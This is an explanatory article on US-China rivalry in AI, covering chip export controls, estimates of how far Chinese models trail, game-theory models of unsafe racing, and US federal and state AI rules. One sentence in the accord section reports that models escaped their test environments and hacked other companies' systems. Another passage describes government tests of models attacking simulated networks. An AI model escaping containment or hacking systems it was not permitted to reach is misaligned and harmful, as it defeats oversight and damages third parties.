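# Great-power rivalry, AI governance and the military misuse of AI

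## The competing states and what they compete for

Great-power rivalry in artificial intelligence (AI) is the contest among states, chiefly the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems and use them to gain economic and military strength. The contest affects governance because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to refuse rules its rivals have not accepted. It can also raise the risk of military misuse, from unlawful attacks to accidents, because armed forces in a hurry may field systems they have barely tested. Russia takes part mostly as a military power. Some smaller states have influence beyond their size because they have factories, money or votes that the large powers need.

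### Models, chips and controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its core is a set of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets or adjusts the weights. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question, write a program or identify a vehicle in drone footage. Both need compute, a term for both computing work and the hardware that does it. Most of the hardware used for frontier models consists of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, which are built for these calculations.

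An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or services can go to listed places or users. Arms control is agreement between states to limit weapons or how they use them, often with a way to check compliance. A government can impose export controls without its rival's consent, which arms control requires.

Chips suit both kinds of rule better than models do. A thief who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, but nobody can copy a chip without a factory, and very few factories can make one. Nvidia and a handful of other firms, mostly American, design the chips. For the stages after design, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, name the suppliers:

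| Stage | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Printing the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) alone |
| Fabrication | Making the processor itself | TSMC (Taiwan), for almost all advanced processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory that feeds the processor data fast enough | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
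| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory into one unit | TSMC, with no alternative at comparable scale |

ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The United States has used this dependence on a single supplier to restrict China's access to advanced chips since 2022. It needs other governments to cooperate, because most of the main firms in the chip supply chain are regulated by Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The restrictions are also less effective for chips already sold than for new ones, and Chinese companies can use chips in third countries over the internet.

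The present distribution of frontier AI chips is lopsided. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million worldwide, of which 1.12 million, or about 5.5 per cent, belong to owners in China. China's true share could be higher, since another 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

### The United States

The Trump administration states its aim in the title of its AI plan, "Winning the Race". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and Chinese models, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses it, describes it as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, VOA reported, although the two governments agreed after their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents.

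The United States largely has the capacity to match its ambition. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The leading American companies also have roughly 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. That estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It is widely cited, including in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, but these citations do not independently confirm it.

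The US government itself can do less, because private companies own the models and their interests diverge from Washington's. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents with their systems, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems inclined to follow, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek survey of the competition. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models and run them on local servers. Many American firms would dislike a ban on those models, though some officials in Washington would welcome one.

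### China

In 2017, China's State Council set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China also presents itself as a champion of international rules, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported an AI institution within the United Nations framework. Neither document shows what China can build. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers habitually mistake Chinese policy ambitions for achievements and national resources for usable capability.

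Electricity is her clearest example. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Chinese industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity is no use for AI without chips. Cheap electricity lets Chinese firms tolerate less efficient chips, but it cannot replace the advanced processors and memory they lack.

The evidence on talent is more mixed. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. Qian counters that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Both can be right, because Qian's figure covers only people who had already left China and so excludes graduates who never leave.

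China's AI industry is broad and short of money. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, from large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Most of the Chinese companies publicly release the weights of their best models, which wins users abroad but makes it hard to earn revenue. 80,000 Hours estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A shortage of chips affects the whole industry, whereas a strategy aimed at one leading company would miss most of it.

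### Russia

President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia is far from leading. Its main developers, Sber and Yandex, build models chiefly for the Russian-speaking market, Western sanctions have restricted its chip imports since 2022, and no Russian model has reached the frontier.

Russia matters for other reasons. Its war against Ukraine has given its forces years of experience with drones and the software that guides them, under conditions that reward speed over careful testing. Russia and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear warheads, so any use of AI in nuclear warning or command concerns Moscow directly. Russia can also block agreements. It has a veto in the UN Security Council and belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that,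 once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The CCW decides by consensus of its 128 parties, so one determined state can block a text even if its own AI industry is weak.

### Other states

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan matter because of their roles in the chip supply chain; Japan makes machines and chemicals that chip factories need. Taiwan's position is the most delicate, because China claims the island and a war over it would endanger the supply of chips to both sides. The European Union has so far done more to regulate AI than to build it. Its AI Act binds companies that sell into its market but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its best-known developer, Mistral of France, trails the American leaders. The UK has a government laboratory, the AI Security Institute (AISI), that tests the leading models. Like France, the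 UK has nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto. Israel matters chiefly as a military user of AI with recent combat experience. India has a vast market, a large engineering workforce and nuclear weapons, and avoids aligning itself with either side. The Gulf states offer capital and energy for data centres and want American chips in return. The United Arab Emirates has also trained its own models, including Falcon-40B in 2023.

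### How far Chinese models trail

How cautious Washington thinks it can be depends partly on how large it believes its lead is. Some of the most detailed public measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, with closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Since Chinese companies release the weights of most of their best models and the leading American companies do not, this also roughly compares the two countries.

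In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The test is lenient because it counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of repeated re-estimates of the scores. Requiring a higher score outright lengthens the gap to six months. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153.5 five months earlier, so on scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released.

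*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, covers only cyberattack skills. It puts two Chinese open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then had it attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

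DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so the headline range understates DeepSeek's lag on longer attacks. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. The narrowing may not have lasted. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

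Neither figure measures the gap between the two countries, because openness doesn't match nationality exactly. Alibaba has kept the weights of some Qwen models private, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller models. When Epoch AI compared the countries directly, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

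Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the tests used. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, using 16 benchmarks, some with unpublished questions. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it fixed its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Its assessment of another Chinese model was also close to the British one. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Developers can tune a model to published questions, which is a good reason to trust the longer estimates more.

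All these comparisons also rely on release dates, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's author personally estimates that this adds two months to the American lead.

Some sources report almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent in October. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored less than 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, yet it was months behind in time. But the Stanford report also says the two countries have traded the lead since early 2025, which directly contradicts Epoch, and the government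 tests with unpublished questions favour Epoch's account.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, divided opinion in the same way. The survey in El Financiero rated it practically equal to Anthropic's best model. In the survey's trial, building a website for a fictional coffee shop cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Most of the seven models tested produced a fully working site, so the trial showed how they differed in price but little about how they differed in ability. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models on a much harder task, turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

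Most of this evidence fits a lag of roughly six to nine months in general ability, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag may settle at the upper end of that range. There is no such estimate for military strength. An army can do a great deal with a model that is half a year old, and its strength also depends on how many chips the state can devote to inference and how well its forces integrate the software.

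### Four possible responses

A government facing a rival in AI can compete, deny, deter or agree. Competing means building faster, with more money and data centres and often with fewer rules. Denying means withholding what the rival needs, mainly chips and the machines that make them, but also access to AI models. Deterring means preventing an action by making the rival expect to lose more than it would gain, for instance by threatening to sabotage a project that looks dangerous. Agreeing means accepting limits in exchange for limits on the rival, through anything from a hotline to a treaty with inspectors.

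Governments mix these approaches, which causes trouble. In 2026 Washington is competing with China, denying it chips and talking to it, all at once. A state that cannot buy chips has good reason to build its own and to doubt the other side's goodwill in negotiations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, also says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A rival that believes this will hesitate to sign any agreement that locks in the current balance.

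## How competition between states can reduce safety

Two governments can both prefer to develop AI carefully and still hurry, because neither knows what the other will do. In a race dynamic like this, each competitor takes fewer precautions because it expects others to move ahead. Political scientists studied this problem in naval and nuclear arms races long before anyone applied it to AI. Other researchers have since modelled technology races in which haste can cause a disaster for everyone, including countries that never took part. How far safety falls depends mostly on how much each side fears losing, how close the race is and what the competitors know about each other.

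### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows threaten only burglars, but states have few options that are as harmless to others. Britain before the First World War needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon. Jervis thinks the British were partly right, but they often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

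AI creates the same difficulty. A model that finds flaws in a country's own computer networks for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's.

The dilemma is most acute when a state would suffer badly if it trusted a rival that then took advantage. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see how trouble on the Continent developed because the sea protected it. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not safely do the same. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about racing in AI is also about how bad it would be to come second.

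### Caution and speed as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between caution and speed in developing a dangerous technology. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome, 1 is its worst, and A's result comes first. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state most prefers to choose speed while the other chooses caution.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is cautious | B speeds |
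|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A speeds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B chooses caution, state A gets a payoff of 4 from speed and 3 from caution. If B chooses speed, A gets 2 from speed and 1 from caution. Speed is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore choose speed and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had chosen caution.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

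| Stag hunt | B is cautious | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A speeds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both states prefer shared caution to any other outcome. If A is sure that B will be cautious, caution gives A a payoff of 4 and speed gives it only 3. If A expects B to speed, A does better by speeding too, since it gets 2 rather than 1. Shared caution and a race are both stable, and fear that the other state will speed can be enough to cause a race.

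Assurance, meaning credible evidence that the other side is holding back, can solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a state that knows its rival is being cautious can win by speeding up. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma would also have to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing breaches. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely becomes more like a stag hunt, but this helps little if the first state to finish gains a permanent advantage, because the game is then not repeated.

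How much assurance a state needs depends on the stakes. If the rankings are treated as actual values and A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, then in the stag hunt caution is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A and speed is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so caution is better when p is above one half. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing to build superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use more lopsided payoffs: 10 for shared caution, 2 for speeding alone, 1 for a race and 0 for being left behind. (Their table makes sense only with the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, caution is better when p is above one in nine. This is why they think verification, which means gathering evidence that a rival is keeping an agreement, could work even if it were far from perfect.

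Governments do not disclose how they value the possible outcomes, and a state that speeds up AI development out of fear looks just like one that does so out of ambition. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games, though used in political science, are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The games are still useful for working out what a proposed agreement would have to achieve.

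### How much safety a lead buys

In the tables, a state is either cautious or fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model that also allows any level of safety in between. Several teams, which can stand for states, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

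A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader picks safety level s. To overtake, the laggard has to drop its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning that way is also about s − Δ, because a win pays 1 and is safe with that probability. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

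s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The probability of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the leader chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for s and explain in words that the laggard's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

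With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 per cent. The laggard then gains nothing by overtaking, because its expected payoff is 0.3 whether it wins at a safety level of 0.3 or lets the leader win (0.5 × 0.6).

Nobody can measure a country's lead or enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the formula does show that reducing hostility can be as useful as getting further ahead, because halving e lowers the risk as much as doubling Δ.

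### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can increase the danger. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In their model a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

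| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead. Dropping a precaution then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, and makes its victory more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, two nearly equal teams know they are close, and each can win the whole prize by being slightly less careful than the other. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, so a reckless team wins only if its rival is weak too. The second row shows that making all capabilities public can still be safer than having each team know only its own, when enmity is lower and skill matters little.

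These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by varying decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead turns into victory. When the better performer always wins, the model reproduces the Δ/e formula. In this model, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the danger from rivals who learn that they are close.

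Decisiveness tends to rise as the route to a technology becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending on the bomb rose sharply. On this account, openness about AI capabilities is safer while nobody knows how to build a decisive system than near the end of a race.

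### The missile gap

Rivals can also badly misjudge each other's strength. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and hurried to build more. In 1961 it learned that its estimates were wrong. By then it had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

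Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a bluff that backfired. Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would think it was too far behind to compete and would give way. But Khrushchev offered no proof, so the Americans believed they were behind without knowing by how much, and in the model a state in that position takes more risks. Better intelligence probably would not have been enough to prevent the buildup, since the American arsenal had passed 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after Washington discovered its mistake.

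Fear of a rival's progress also drove the development of the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail are conflicting, so states could again overestimate a rival's progress.

### Races that unfold over time

In the models described so far, each state chooses its safety level once. In practice, a state can wait until a technology is safer, or change course when a rival does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that learn over time and decide in each period whether to deploy or wait. If the state that is behind is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits unless it catches up. If it is very hostile and fairly close, it will cut corners on safety, because that might let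 it win and it probably cannot win otherwise.

In that situation, the risk falls if the team that is behind catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the risk is greatest when the teams are level. Export controls on chips could therefore reduce or increase the risk if they widen the American lead. The effect depends largely on whether they leave China too far behind to compete or just close enough to take risks to catch up.

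Stafford and colleagues also found that research into making a technology safer can backfire, because states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions than they would otherwise have dared to use. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the total risk. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Sometimes neither side has a reason to break this bargain.

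Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when rivals would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their model has two firms, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

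Let λ be the effective rate of disaster during a race, and k the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both advance at full speed. Starting level with each other and with the safety threshold, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)k.

Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and racing raises profits by 4 per cent a year. The firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research if the risk exceeds about 2 per cent a year, but one firm might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is stable, but lasting restraint between firms that start level is not. At intermediate risk, both are stable, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, only restraint is stable. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour restraint.

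Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This problem already exists, because American companies delay releasing their strongest AI models.

These findings about information differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other. The teams learn only how much safety they must give up to win, but the firms can also use information to catch each other breaking away. States can change course too, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to most of the competition between Washington and Beijing. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit better just before a decisive breakthrough, when a state that falls behind has no time to respond.

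Rivalry among companies adds to rivalry among states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work (University of Chicago Harris School, 2026). In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of that pool goes towards speed (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

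*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental evidence. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The results linked unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as to a taste for risk. However, each participant's risk affected only that participant, whereas in the race models a disaster strikes both sides. Individuals in an experiment also may not behave like governments.

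### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

The case for racing is strongest for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates of racing expect the first state that builds it to gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to disable a rival's nuclear forces. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial advantage in compute.

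Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing a mistake. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, or to steal the model. An AI that could overpower armies would also be especially dangerous to lose control of, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the state did keep control of the AI, the few people in charge would have similar power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. States that understood these risks would prefer mutual restraint, so Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

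*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that advocates of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

The main reply is that a secure lead gives a state time to be cautious. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this, since a larger lead (Δ) allows the leader to be safer. Caution may also do little to slow the leader. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in compute.

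Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would let the United States hold a secure lead without interfering only under one of three conditions. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely given the data centres, electricity and staff involved. Or the rival might still expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for caution.

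This answer assumes that the rival is either fully aware or completely unaware. A government that thought superintelligence was possible but distant might neither attack nor race, and the leader could then keep its advantage for some time. An attack on the United States would also risk nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, but think a rival might still judge a limited strike worth the risk.

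The case for a secure lead also has a weakness, because a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to work on safety. If the American lead is about seven months, a complete pause would use it up in seven months, assuming China continued at the same pace. The low estimate of how much caution would slow development covers concrete safety measures, but not the time needed to learn to control a superintelligence, which nobody knows.

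*The Manhattan Trap* uses a numerical example to show how the decision to build superintelligence can depend on how likely a rival is to build it. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, so it builds. If it could become confident that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 per cent, holding back would be the better choice.

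Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted dominance, and trusted itself to control the system, would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which assurance fails. Some language used in the United States gives Beijing grounds to suspect that Washington wants dominance. Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The argument is persuasive against a crash programme to win a decisive advantage, but much weaker against a general effort to stay ahead in AI, which Katzke and Futerman say need not involve such a programme.

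### The dispute over the arms-race description

Calling this competition an arms race can mislead. The term usually describes rivals building up weapons of a kind that already exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish this from a race to invent something new, where the technology itself can cause a disaster even if nobody starts a war. Ordinary arms races also do not reliably end in war. Early studies found that rapid arming and war tend to go together, but later ones found this only for some kinds of arms race.

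Most uses of AI are civilian. If its benefits arrive gradually as businesses and armies adopt it, the state that uses AI most widely may gain more than the state that invents it first. No single moment would then decide the race, and states would have little reason to abandon caution to develop AI a few months earlier. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence, which they assume would bring a sudden leap in military power.

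Describing the AI race as a contest between two states also leaves out many participants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players and lists the absence of private companies and smaller states among its limitations. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove the pressure to hurry unless it also bound such actors.

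Another objection is that describing AI competition as an arms race itself changes policy. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and some safety organisations of using a "purported AI arms race" to justify their own view of how much risk is acceptable, without democratic debate. Jervis mentions a much older case that shows how this can happen. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would follow if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building, but left out the possibility that neither country would build.

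People also disagree about whether China is racing for the same goal as the leading American companies. China could reach its 2030 goal for AI innovation without building superintelligence. Its small share of the world's AI chips would make a race to superintelligence hard to win, although that doesn't show what China intends. In the United States, a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Katzke and Futerman judged that most US policymakers still wanted only a general technological advantage.

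The main argument for a crash programme to build superintelligence in the United States is that China is seeking it too. If that is wrong, the argument fails, and starting a programme could give Beijing a reason to start its own. If China is seeking superintelligence, American restraint alone would not remove the danger, and each government would need evidence that the other was holding back.

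## How rivalry shapes domestic rules and company commitments

The fear of coming second also shapes ordinary laws and company policies. In Washington, opponents of a rule on AI often object that it would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Wang and Bequelin observe in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos* that almost every serious proposal to restrain American AI companies meets this objection. In a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

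The objection depends on the assumptions that the rule would significantly delay American companies and that Chinese companies would not lose time too. Each assumption is true for only some rules.

### Federal rules in the United States

The argument that strict safety rules would hand America's advantage to China appears to have worked in Congress. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that technology lobbyists used this argument to reverse a push for regulation. Senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. One said that AI could be very destructive, but overly aggressive rules would mean "ceding ground to China". The companies that would have had to comply had their own reasons to make this argument, so its success doesn't prove that fear of China was decisive.

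The Trump administration has made the argument official policy. Its AI plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous regulations", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed an order against differing state laws. The administration has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal in July 2026, according to the AI policy database AGORA's entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

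On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, which led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* calls the order "largely toothless" and reports that officials were wary of undercutting the American lead. The government had not published the framework by September, when a group of advocates asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could not judge what the reviews would achieve or how much the reviews would cost companies.

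The administration has been much more willing to impose binding rules that keep AI away from foreigners. Ten days after the June order, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had made it suspend foreign access to two of its models (Hendrix, 2026, *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). A general dislike of regulation therefore cannot fully explain the weak federal safety rules. Rivalry with China gives Washington a reason to avoid rules that might slow American companies, but also a reason to restrict who can use their models.

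### The White House accord

Pressure for safety rules grew in the summer of 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Trump continued to treat regulation as helping China. In September he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

On 29 September he and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred name for AI in general. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

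- Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

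Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They will meet to develop standards, and the accord's text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

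None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or specifies when it must hold a model back. The accord could still help with competition inside the United States, because the main developers all accepted the same checks at once, so none bears the burden alone. However, a company under pressure could choose a lenient auditor, and the accord contains no penalty for doing so.

### State laws and Trump's November remarks

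Some US states have passed binding AI laws despite the argument that regulation would help China overtake the United States. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws mainly require disclosure and neither limits the pace of development, so it is harder to argue that they would make the United States lose its lead.

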